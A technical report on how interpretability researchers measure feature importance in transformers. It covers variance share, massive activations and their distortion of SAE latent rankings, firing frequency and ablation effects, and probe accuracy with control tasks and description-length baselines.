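Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers with a four-layer encoder, which reads the whole input, and a four-layer decoder, which writes the answers one after another. In the first task, the input was a string of letters and the model had to report eight features of separate parts of it. Four required an exact match to a target sequence of one to four letters, three required all but one letter to match, and the last was whether the number of matching letters was odd.

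In the final encoder layer, no feature explained much of the variance. Features that involved more letters tended to have larger shares, and more complex features had smaller ones. In the last decoder layer, simpler features again explained more of the variance, as did features that the model reported earlier. The order was randomized across 128 datasets, so the effect of position was not due to which particular features came first.

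The second task used strings of balanced brackets with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. The model predicted the type of the first bracket, the type of the first bracket at the deepest level, the maximum depth, the number of outermost pairs, and the largest number of pairs directly inside any one pair. In the encoder, maximum depth explained the most variance. In the decoder, the type of the first bracket explained the most, and the features that depended on nesting explained much less. The models did not learn all five features equally well, but across 32 seeds, accuracy on a feature did not clearly correlate with the variance it explained.

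A feature can rank first in one part of a transformer and near the bottom in another. In the decoder, the researchers measured each feature at the position where the model outputs it, so each feature's share is computed from different activations and divided by a different total variance.

In a third task, on simple English sentences, the identity of the noun in a given role explained far more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural. This is probably because noun identity has many possible values, each with its own logit, while grammatical number has only two.

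### What a smaller push shows

In the pushing experiment, Lampinen and colleagues added multiples of each feature's difference vector to the MLP's last hidden layer. A large enough push along the easy feature's vector changed the easy answer on every test input and never changed the hard one. Likewise, a large enough push along the hard feature's vector changed the hard answer on every test input and never changed the easy one, except at very large pushes.

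The hard feature needed the smaller push because the activations for inputs with and without it are closer together. To answer both questions with similar confidence, the output layer needs larger weights on the hard feature, just as the neuron needed a larger weight on the bracket feature in the two-feature example.

The experiments show that variance share does not measure a feature's computational role, since features with the same role can differ tenfold in variance share. A high-variance feature can still be important, since the easy feature completely determined its output. Variance also has other effects. Noise of a given size is more likely to flip a low-variance feature, and new classifiers trained on the network's activations relied more on the easy feature than the hard one when both were highly and equally predictive of the label.

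The bias also affects which features researchers find. SAEs are trained to minimize squared reconstruction error, and capturing high-variance features reduces that error most. The 2025 follow-up warns of a "streetlight effect", in which the field studies the features that are easiest to detect. Interventions do not fully solve this, because researchers usually use the same variance-based tools to choose what to intervene on.

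Ignoring variance does not work either. The MLP has 64 units in its last hidden layer but only two outputs, so at most two independent directions in that layer can affect the answers. Most of the layer's low-variance directions are noise.

Ranking SAE latents by size can also be misleading in a language model. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied sentences that the model must complete with the right person's name. Its SAE explained 99.7% of the variance at the last position, and the ten latents with the largest coefficients on each input explained 84%. The fifteen latents identified as carrying information about names explained only 30.7%. The comparison favours the first group, which can change with every input, but a ranking by size would still put much of the task-related information low on the list.

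### High variance with little effect

The opposite error is to assume that a direction with high variance must matter. After the final normalization in GPT-2 small, two of the 768 directions hold 90% of the variance. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, removed the variation along both while keeping their average values, and the model's predictions on a test passage were no worse. When he instead kept the top 32 principal components, which hold 99% of the variance, and removed the variation along all the others, perplexity rose from 29.3 to 269. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

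Quemy also moved the activation the same distance along different directions and measured the change in the output probabilities in nats, the unit of the loss. Moving along the eight directions with the most variance changed the probabilities by 0.12 nats on average, compared with 0.56 for eight random directions and 6.0 for the eight directions to which the output is most sensitive. A large change in activation can have little effect if, for example, it raises all the logits by nearly the same amount, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

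This is not true of every small model. In the final layer of Pythia-70M, it takes 309 of 512 directions to reach 90% of the variance. In that layer, variance worked as well as effect on the logits for choosing which directions to keep. Keeping the 32 directions with the most variance gave a perplexity of 276, against 285 for 32 chosen by their effect on the logits.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found a similar concentration in GPT-2's middle layers and proposed that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. This makes sense as a rough approximation, but Salfati also reports that sensitivity is about the same in all directions. The product would then be as concentrated as the variance, which does not fit the damage done by removing the low-variance directions. Quemy's measurements fit that damage better because they show sensitivity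 differing fiftyfold between groups of directions.

### Massive activations

Much of the variance in middle layers comes from massive activations, which are enormous values in a handful of residual stream coordinates at a few positions. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size and occur in coordinates 447, 378 and 138 of GPT-2. These coordinates are an exception to the rule that single coordinates have no special role. Massive activations occur mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as punctuation, and their values hardly depend on the text.

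Massive activations carry little information about the input, but they appear to have a function. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to attend somewhere. Many heads then attend to an uninformative early token, called an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which mainly studied the larger Llama and Qwen models, explains how massive activations help heads do this. Normalization divides the vector by its length, which a few coordinates dominate, so the other coordinates shrink towards zero. The normalized vector is then nearly the same every time, and heads can learn to recognize it.

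*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) says earlier researchers found that removing massive activations makes a model collapse, and that small GPT-2 models do not develop them if their attention layers have explicit bias terms. The details may depend on the architecture. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* fixed the three largest coordinates at zero or at their median, and concluded that Llama routes its attention sink through them, while models with GPT-2's type of normalization implement it elsewhere.

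A value that is nearly constant across first tokens can still account for most of the variance, because it is absent at most other positions. In GPT-2, the massive activations are about 3,000 in size. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), tokens with very large activations make up 1.4% of the text. With p = 0.014 and |Δ| ≈ 3,000, the formula p(1 − p)|Δ|² gives a variance of about 124,000. The paper's error figures imply a variance of about 4,100 outside the main direction, so that direction should hold about 97% of the total, which is close to the measured 96.9%.

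All other features in that layer together account for the remaining 3.1% of the variance. A feature that accounts for a tenth of the variance outside the main direction therefore accounts for only 0.3% of the total.

### How they distort SAE rankings

Delisle and Tan examined the middle layers of ten language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, and found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. For each model, they trained several TopK SAEs with different random seeds, keeping only the 64 largest coefficients on each token. They ranked the latents by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero, and counted a latent as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent in another SAE.

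In GPT-2, the latents with the largest ablation effects recurred less reliably across runs than latents chosen at random. An average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

The SAE can build the dominant direction in many ways. Suppose the activation is a·v, where v is the first principal component. One latent pointing along v can reproduce it exactly. So can two latents that lean away from v in opposite directions:

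d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v. If both latents have the coefficient a/(2 cos θ), their u parts cancel and the sum is a·v. Any u and any angle θ below 90° work equally well, so each training run can produce a different set of latents.

Setting one of the two latents to zero breaks their cancellation along u. With θ = 60°, the reconstruction loses half of its value along v and gains a component of 0.87a along u, where the original activation was zero. If a is 3,000, the error along u is about 2,600. Setting both latents to zero would leave no error along u.

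To test whether this explains the large ablation effects, Delisle and Tan removed only part of each top-50 latent's contribution in GPT-2. Removing the part along the first principal component raised the loss by a total of 0.06 nats over the 50 separate ablations. Removing the perpendicular part raised it by 4.71 nats, nearly the same as the 4.83 nats from removing the latents entirely. These latents rank highly mainly because the SAE needs them to cancel each other's errors, so their high rank is weak evidence of what the language model itself relies on.

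The dominant direction also makes SAEs look more accurate than they are. If w₁ is its share of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share outside the direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w₁)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. The gap is smaller but still large in the three small models that Delisle and Tan tested:

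| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance along the first principal component | 96.9% | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Total variance the SAE misses | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Variance outside that component the SAE misses | 14.1% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| Latents that recur, whole dictionary | 46.6% | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| Latents that recur, top 50 by ablation effect | 5.5% | 47.5% | 13.0% |
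| Top 50 after training without the component | 73.0% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Top 50 after excluding aligned latents | 77.5% | 81.5% | 87.0% |

### Correcting for the dominant direction

The last two rows of the table show the main corrections. In the first of these, Delisle and Tan subtract the first principal component from the activations, train the SAE on the rest, and add the component back before the language model uses the reconstruction. The language model still receives the component, which it depends on, but the SAE no longer uses latents to represent it. On GPT-2's large-activation tokens, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents for this one direction.

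The other correction works on an existing SAE. It excludes from the ranking every latent whose squared cosine with the first principal component is at least 0.01, about eight times the average for a random direction in 768 dimensions. In GPT-2, this removes 2.3% of the latents and lowers the mean ablation effect of the top 50 from 0.097 to 0.013 nats, so most of the apparent importance at the top of the original ranking came from the excluded latents.

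For GPT-2, leaving the first position of each text out of the loss used for ranking is almost enough. In a separate set of runs, this raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. It will not work for every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component still holds 99.7% of the variance without the first position.

Adding a small penalty on the sum of the latents' coefficients to the SAE's training objective also helps. Two latents that lean away from v need coefficients that add up to a/cos θ, while a single aligned latent needs only a, so the penalty favours the aligned solution. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error or the number of active latents.

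The language model may not use a latent even if it recurs across training runs. Delisle and Tan tested this by editing five latents from each ranking to try to make a model switch between "is" and "are". In GPT-2, the edits never succeeded with the standard ranking and succeeded 9% of the time with the ranking without aligned latents. In Pythia-160M, they never succeeded with any ranking. The corrected rankings are more reliable, but in small models they have not yet been much better at finding latents that control behaviour.

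### Outlier dimensions that predict common words

Some unusually large values affect predictions directly. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studies last-layer coordinates that are extreme on at least half of all inputs. Massive activations, by contrast, occur at only a few positions and mostly in the middle layers.

Pythia-12B has 36 such outlier dimensions out of 5,120. Setting them to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, while setting 36 random dimensions to zero changed it by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Without the outlier dimensions, the model also predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. With only the outlier dimensions, it predicted just 195, most often "the".

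The outlier dimensions raise the logits of common words regardless of context, and the other dimensions must outweigh this effect when a rarer word fits better. Even when Pythia-12B correctly predicts "States", the outlier dimensions strongly raise the logit of "the". These dimensions appeared after about 3,000 to 4,000 training steps, although the model had already learned to favour common words by step 500.

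Five of the eight models in the study used outlier dimensions in this way. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, setting them to zero lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so extreme values alone do not show that a dimension has this function. All eight models have at least 7 billion parameters, so small transformers may differ.

These results are compatible with Quemy's finding that two high-variance directions in GPT-2 hardly matter. Quemy removed only the variation along each direction and kept the average, while Macocco and colleagues removed both. A nearly constant push towards common words has a large magnitude but little variance, so keeping the average would leave most of it in place.

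## How often a feature fires

The share of variance in the last section depends partly on how often a feature is present. Many researchers also report this frequency on its own, because measuring it only requires counting the tokens on which the feature is active. But the count depends on several choices unrelated to the network, and it doesn't measure what the feature does when it fires.

### What counts as firing

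*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defines firing frequency as the share of inputs on which the size of a feature's coefficient reaches a threshold ε:

ν = P(|f| ≥ ε)

Researchers often count an SAE latent as firing on a token if its coefficient is above zero. A higher threshold can lower the frequency a lot. Suppose a latent has a nonzero coefficient on 5% of tokens, and those coefficients follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Its frequency is 5% at a threshold of 0, 1.8% at a threshold of 1 and 0.25% at a threshold of 3.

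Whether a latent passes a fixed threshold also depends on the scale of its coefficients, which is arbitrary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) removes this dependence by multiplying each coefficient by the length of the latent's vector.

How often a latent fires also depends on the SAE's activation rule. With a ReLU, a latent fires whenever the encoder gives it a positive value. A JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero, which removes many weak false firings. In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest values on each token, a latent can stop firing just because other latents' values have grown. As *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) explains, k sets the number of active latents directly, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs control it through a penalty in the training loss.

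The average number of active latents per token equals the sum of all latents' firing frequencies. A TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 64 therefore has an average firing frequency of 0.39%. Doubling k doubles that average, even though the language model is unchanged.

How often the most active latents fire also differs between SAE types. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the most active latent in a typical TopK SAE fired on about 60% of inputs, compared with at least 99% in four other types. Usually only 0.02–0.04% of an SAE's latents fired on more than 90% of inputs, but in one JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model, 10% did. The ranking of types can depend on the cutoff. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. At a cutoff of 1%, the results were mixed.

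How often a latent fires depends on the text. A latent for French fires often on French novels and almost never on English code. Small samples also miss rare latents. Templeton and colleagues call a latent dead if it never fires in a sample of 10 million tokens, but a latent that fires once per 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of not firing in such a sample. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) covers only latents with at least 15 activating text samples in 2 million tokens, which excludes most latents that fire less than about once in 130,000 tokens.

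Firings also cluster within documents. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, found that "of" is spread evenly across documents, while "Tokyo" is concentrated in a few. An estimate of how often a latent about Tokyo fires is therefore less certain than it would be if the same number of tokens were independent, and sampling many short documents is better than sampling a few long ones.

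### The concept, the latent and the output

It is easy to confuse how often a concept occurs in the text, how often an SAE latent for it fires, and how often that firing changes the model's output.

The frequencies of the concept and the latent are linked by precision, the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present, and recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires:

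latent frequency × precision = concept frequency × recall

If a concept is present on 1% of tokens, a latent with 90% precision and 60% recall fires on 0.67% of tokens. The latent fires as often as the concept occurs whenever its precision equals its recall, even if both are low.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) measured precision and recall on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The best type of SAE reached a combined F1 score of about 0.88. A latent with 88% precision and 88% recall would fire exactly as often as its feature, but 12% of its firings would be false. When the researchers allowed more active latents per token, the latents fired more often even though the true features were as common as before, so recall rose and precision fell.

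A latent can systematically miss occurrences of its feature. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a latent that fired on tokens starting with "S" but not on "short", where a more specific latent had by far the largest ablation effect. Training favors this arrangement because one active latent is sparser than two. As a result, the general latent's firing frequency understates how often the model represents the first letter.

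Latents can also fire on tokens that don't mention the concept they represent. Zhang and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B to answer a question in Chinese. A latent for speaking Chinese fired on the word "Chinese" and again on later tokens such as the colon and "the". To see how general this was, they ran the base model on about 5 million tokens and linked each latent to every token type on which it fired at least once. The ten most common token types, mainly punctuation and short function words, were linked to 76% of the latents in layer 20, and the full stop alone was linked to 51%.

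These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. The ten token types probably make up nearly a fifth of the text, so a latent that fired on seven tokens chosen at random would fire on at least one of those types about 79% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' steering experiments are better evidence that such firings affect the model's output. When they activated the Chinese latent only on the final line break of an English prompt, the model answered in Chinese.

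Some features have no clear frequency because they have a value on every token, such as the token's distance from the start of its sentence. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, and found some that track such positions. Many of these frequent latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, as though the SAE had used two latents for one line. How often each latent in a pair fires depends on where the SAE divides the line.

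How often a latent fires doesn't measure how often it changes the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang (2026) removed each active latent in many contexts and compared the changes in the logits. Few latents had a consistent effect. To count how often a latent changes the output, a researcher therefore needs a second threshold, for the size of the change.

A feature can fire often and still have little effect on the model's output. In one late-layer SAE studied by Sun and colleagues, about 40% of the frequent latents read partly from directions that have little direct effect on the logits. Removing some of these latents changed the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the prediction is, far more than removing random latents did, but removing others had almost no effect. The frequent latents were not just a product of SAE training, because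 when the researchers removed their directions from the activations and trained another SAE, it learned hardly any new frequent latents.

### Frequency times effect

Setting a latent to zero changes nothing on inputs where it is already zero. Its average effect per token is therefore

average ablation effect = firing frequency × average effect per firing

where the effect of a firing includes any changes at later positions. The formula is exact only when the ablation uses zero and every nonzero coefficient counts as a firing. Replacing the coefficient with its mean also changes the tokens on which the latent was silent.

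Consider a common latent and a rare one:

| | Common latent | Rare latent |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 20% | 0.1% |
| Loss saved per firing | 0.01 nats | 2 nats |
| Average loss saved per token | 0.002 nats | 0.002 nats |
| Expected firings in 10,000 tokens | 2,000 | 10 |

The common latent fires 200 times as often, but the rare one reduces the loss 200 times as much when it fires, so both lower the average loss by the same amount. The average alone can't distinguish them, even though removing the common latent would barely change any prediction and removing the rare one would make a few much worse.

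Both factors also help predict a latent's average contribution on other text. If the rare latent fires on 2% of tokens in some specialized text and reduces the loss by as much each time, its average contribution there rises to 0.04 nats.

The rare latent's average effect is harder to measure. Suppose firings are independent and the effect's standard deviation across firings equals its mean. A sample of 10,000 tokens then gives a standard error of about 3% of the mean for the common latent and 45% for the rare one, so the number of firings is worth reporting along with the average.

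### Are frequent latents more causal?

In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared how often latents fire with whether they belong to a causal set, using 20 SAEs of four types. They scored each latent by attribution patching, which estimates the effect of ablating the latent by multiplying its coefficient by the gradient of the output change with respect to that coefficient. The causal set contained the latents whose average score exceeded a threshold.

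Across all 20 SAEs, the rank correlation between how often a latent fired and how likely it was to be causal was only 0.24, although the prediction was above 0.70. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. In standard ReLU SAEs, gated SAEs and p-anneal SAEs, whose sparsity penalty changes during training, the correlation ranged from −0.70 to −0.10, so rarer latents were more likely to be causal. In TopK SAEs it was +0.74.

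Sarkar and Deka attribute the exception to the TopK rule. Latents with large coefficients are more likely to be among the k largest on a token, so they tend to fire more often. Large coefficients also raise the attribution score. In the other SAE types, a latent can fire weakly on many tokens without being among the k largest. The positive correlation may therefore reflect how TopK SAEs work more than how the language model works.

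The negative correlations are surprising because the score is an average over inputs, so it already depends on how often a latent fires. A latent that fires 100 times as often as another can have a lower score only if its average effect per firing is less than a hundredth as large.

It is unclear how far these figures apply to single latents. Elsewhere in the paper, the causal set is usually the top 2% of latents. With a set that small, the rank correlation between a latent's frequency and its membership in the set could not exceed about 0.24 in magnitude. The larger values probably come from a wider causal set or from averages over many latents, and a trend in averages may not hold for the latents within one SAE.

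### Do rare features survive pruning?

Weight pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, pruned three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They removed up to 60% of the weights, either the smallest ones or, with a method called Wanda, those with the smallest product of weight and typical input. They then trained TopK SAEs on the original and pruned models. They counted a latent from the original model's SAE as surviving if it and a latent from the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

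The researchers sorted the original latents into five groups by firing frequency. In Gemma 3 1B, after they removed the smallest 30% of weights, 76% of the latents in the rarest group survived, but only 15% of those in the most common group did. The rank correlation between frequency and survival was −1.0 in 11 of 17 conditions and −0.8 or lower in 15. With only five groups, −1.0 means the survival rate fell at every step from the rarest group to the most common.

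Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning is more likely to damage common latents because they represent generic information that relies on heavily shared weights. They suggest that rare latents depend on more specialized weights that overlap less.

When the researchers trained SAEs on the same model from different random seeds, only 1–4% of latents matched, but 50–80% often matched between original and lightly pruned models. They take this gap as evidence that they were measuring the effect of pruning. However, they used seed 0 as the reference for the comparisons with pruned models, so both SAEs may have started from the same random weights. If they did, that is the most likely reason dictionaries from two different models matched better than two dictionaries from the same model.

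A shared initialisation would favour matches between rare latents in particular. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the average gradient for a latent's direction is proportional to how often the latent is active, so two rare latents could match because neither has moved far from its initial direction. Training the pruned model's SAE from a new seed would test this.

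Across different seeds, the trend is reversed, and latents that fire more often match more closely. *Position* (2025), which argues that SAE research should prioritize consistent features, matched latents between TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. The average cosine similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most common.

Survival also did not predict a larger effect on the output. Borobia and colleagues removed the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched latents one at a time. In the original Gemma 3 1B, the average KL divergence between the output probabilities before and after removal was 0.695 for the best-matched latents and 0.696 for the worst-matched. This is weak evidence that the groups matter equally, because each ablation also replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which missed about 37% of the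 variance. That error alone could account for most of the change. A latent's survival shows that both dictionaries contain a similar direction, but not that either model relies on it.

### Which concepts get a latent

A concept's frequency in the data helps predict whether an SAE has a latent for it. Templeton and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model far larger than the small transformers in this report. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents and looked for latents specific to chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category.

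A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so this frequency was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens. If the same rule held for an SAE with 16,384 live latents, concepts mentioned less than about once per 16,000 tokens would usually lack their own latent.

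A model can have a concept even if the SAE has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Broader latents can also combine to identify a concept, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" do for New York City.

The SAEs' training text resembled the language model's, so this experiment cannot show whether the model represents rare concepts poorly or the SAEs merely miss them. There is evidence for both. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on artificial activations recovered only 9% of the known features, the most frequent ones. The SAEs missed the rest even though all the features were present by construction. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studies language models without SAEs. For relations such as a country's capital,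 how often the two names (France and Paris, for example) appeared together in the training data correlated strongly with how well a linear map could represent the relation.

### Measures that combine frequency and size

Some measures merge frequency with magnitude. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each latent's coefficients over a sample and divide by the total for all latents. If mᵢ is latent i's average coefficient when it fires, its share of total activation is

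pᵢ = νᵢmᵢ / Σⱼ νⱼmⱼ

They then calculate an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If all latents have equal shares of the total activation, F equals the number of latents. If one latent has half the activation and 50 others have 1% each, F is about 14 instead of 51. In one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents fired at least once, but F was 5,600 because latents with small shares add little to it. A rare latent adds little to F even if it has a large effect on the output.

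The result also depends on how a measure combines the two factors. Suppose the common latent from the earlier table has a coefficient of 1 when it fires, and the rare one has a coefficient of 20. The common latent's share of total activation is then ten times the rare one's, but the rare latent's share of variance is 2.5 times the common one's. Their average ablation effects are equal.

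## Probe accuracy

A probe is a second model that predicts a feature's value from the network's activations. Its accuracy directly measures how well that value can be recovered, which the feature's size and firing frequency do not. Researchers often take high accuracy as evidence that the network represents the feature strongly. But a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned, and many features score too close to 100% to be ranked by accuracy.

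### Training and scoring a probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, saves the activation x at one layer and position for each input, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b. For a yes-or-no feature, the probe is usually a logistic regression, which predicts "yes" when w·x + b is above zero. For a numerical feature, it is a linear regression, which minimizes the squared difference between w·x + b and the true value.

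Accuracy depends on how common the feature is. If a feature is present on 1% of tokens, a probe that always predicts that the feature is absent is right 99% of the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging the accuracy on the two classes (balanced accuracy) or by reporting AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

A high score is evidence only that this class of probe can recover the value from these activations, on data like the test data. It does not show that the network uses the value. The value may also be present even when a linear probe scores low.

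### Held-out and shifted test data

A probe with 768 weights can fit almost any labels on a few hundred examples, so only its accuracy on new inputs is informative. A random split into training and test data still cannot reveal a shortcut that works throughout the dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% balanced accuracy on held-out examples, but the tasks also differed in format, which entirely explained the result.

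Changing the test data can reveal that a probe relies on a shortcut. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined a probe meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. When the researchers rewrote ordinary prompts in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect. The researchers fixed the problem by training on prompts in which format and context varied independently.

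Shifted data can also strengthen a positive result. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, for whether a sentence describes something immoral. The sentences came in pairs that differed in a word or two, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. There were four types of pair, and almost none of the differing words appeared in more than one type. A probe trained on three types was 84.8% accurate on the fourth, while a classifier based only on which words occurred was 59.8% accurate, so the probe must have used something more general than the individual words.

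A probe can fail on shifted data even when the activations still contain the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. These probes often failed on a new task, but a probe trained on that task could still predict correctness. The relation between the activations and correctness had changed, so the old direction no longer predicted it well.

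### Control tasks

A flexible probe may learn a task by itself, using activations that only identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an older, recurrent language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same at every occurrence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. A probe could succeed at this second task only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. They call the part-of-speech accuracy minus the random-tag accuracy selectivity.

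| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe was a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and over 21 points more accurate on the random one. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units recovered much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Penalizing large weights or training on fewer sentences could also help, but dropout, then the most popular way to regularize probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

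Two layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer probably makes individual words easier to identify, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the random-tag control task on an untrained model, accuracy dropped substantially, so the activations must contribute to the control score. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is a poor match for real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table.

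A better control targets the shortcut available in the data, which is often position in tasks with a fixed layout. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate unchanged. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B.

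*Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar control on small models that tracked parity, bracket depth or the ordering of three items. The researchers swapped whole sequences of labels between inputs. Control accuracy stayed at the level that position alone predicts, which is about 50% for parity, 24% for bracket depth and 18% for ordering. The real probes reached at least 99.97% on parity and 100% on bracket depth.

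### Untrained networks

Unlike control tasks, which change the labels, a second kind of baseline keeps the network's architecture but replaces its trained weights with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) probed an untrained version of the transformer BERT for whether film reviews were positive, and the probe scored above chance. Random layers can preserve a lot of information about which words are in the input, and words such as "terrible" predict the label.

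What a random baseline tests depends on which weights are randomized. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomized everything above them. Probes for parts of speech were 91.3% accurate on the embeddings alone, 95.7% with the random layers on top and 97.8% with the trained first layer. Random mixing of context therefore accounted for about two thirds of the trained layer's improvement over the embeddings. Randomizing the whole network, including the embeddings, would instead test how much training as a whole contributes to the accuracy.

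### Description length

Voita and Titov also proposed a score that accounts for how hard the probe has to work. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the n labels. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels with a code that treats all K possible labels as equally likely. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use its predictions to encode the next block, and retrain it on the larger set. The total number of bits is

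L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one. A label that the probe predicts with 99% confidence costs 0.014 bits, and one with 50% confidence costs 1 bit. A probe that needs many examples to learn the pattern makes expensive early predictions, even if its final accuracy is high.

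| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code length in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to encode. Code length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. The probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second with one seed and less accurate with another, but the two layers' code lengths differed clearly with both.

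Description length is easy to add to an existing experiment, since it only requires retraining the probe on growing subsets of the data.

### Why accuracy saturates

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, probed a code model with 1.5 billion parameters for 164 elements of Python. Each probe had to distinguish an element in its normal role from the same token elsewhere, such as "for" in a loop from "for" in a comment. With random weights, the median accuracy was 65.3% and no probe reached 99%. In the trained model, 145 to 148 of the 164 probes reached 99%, depending on the checkpoint. The probes easily passed the untrained-network test, but most of their scores were too close together to rank the features.

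Probe accuracy barely improves once the activations with and without a feature are well separated. Suppose they form two equally common Gaussian clouds whose centres are 2a apart along the probe's direction. If each cloud has a standard deviation of s in that direction, the best possible accuracy is Φ(a/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 84% when a/s is 1, 97.7% when it is 2 and 99.87% when it is 3. In the two-feature example at the start, a/s is 5 for "a bracket is open" and 30 for "the text is in French", so both probes would score 100% on any test set of ordinary size.

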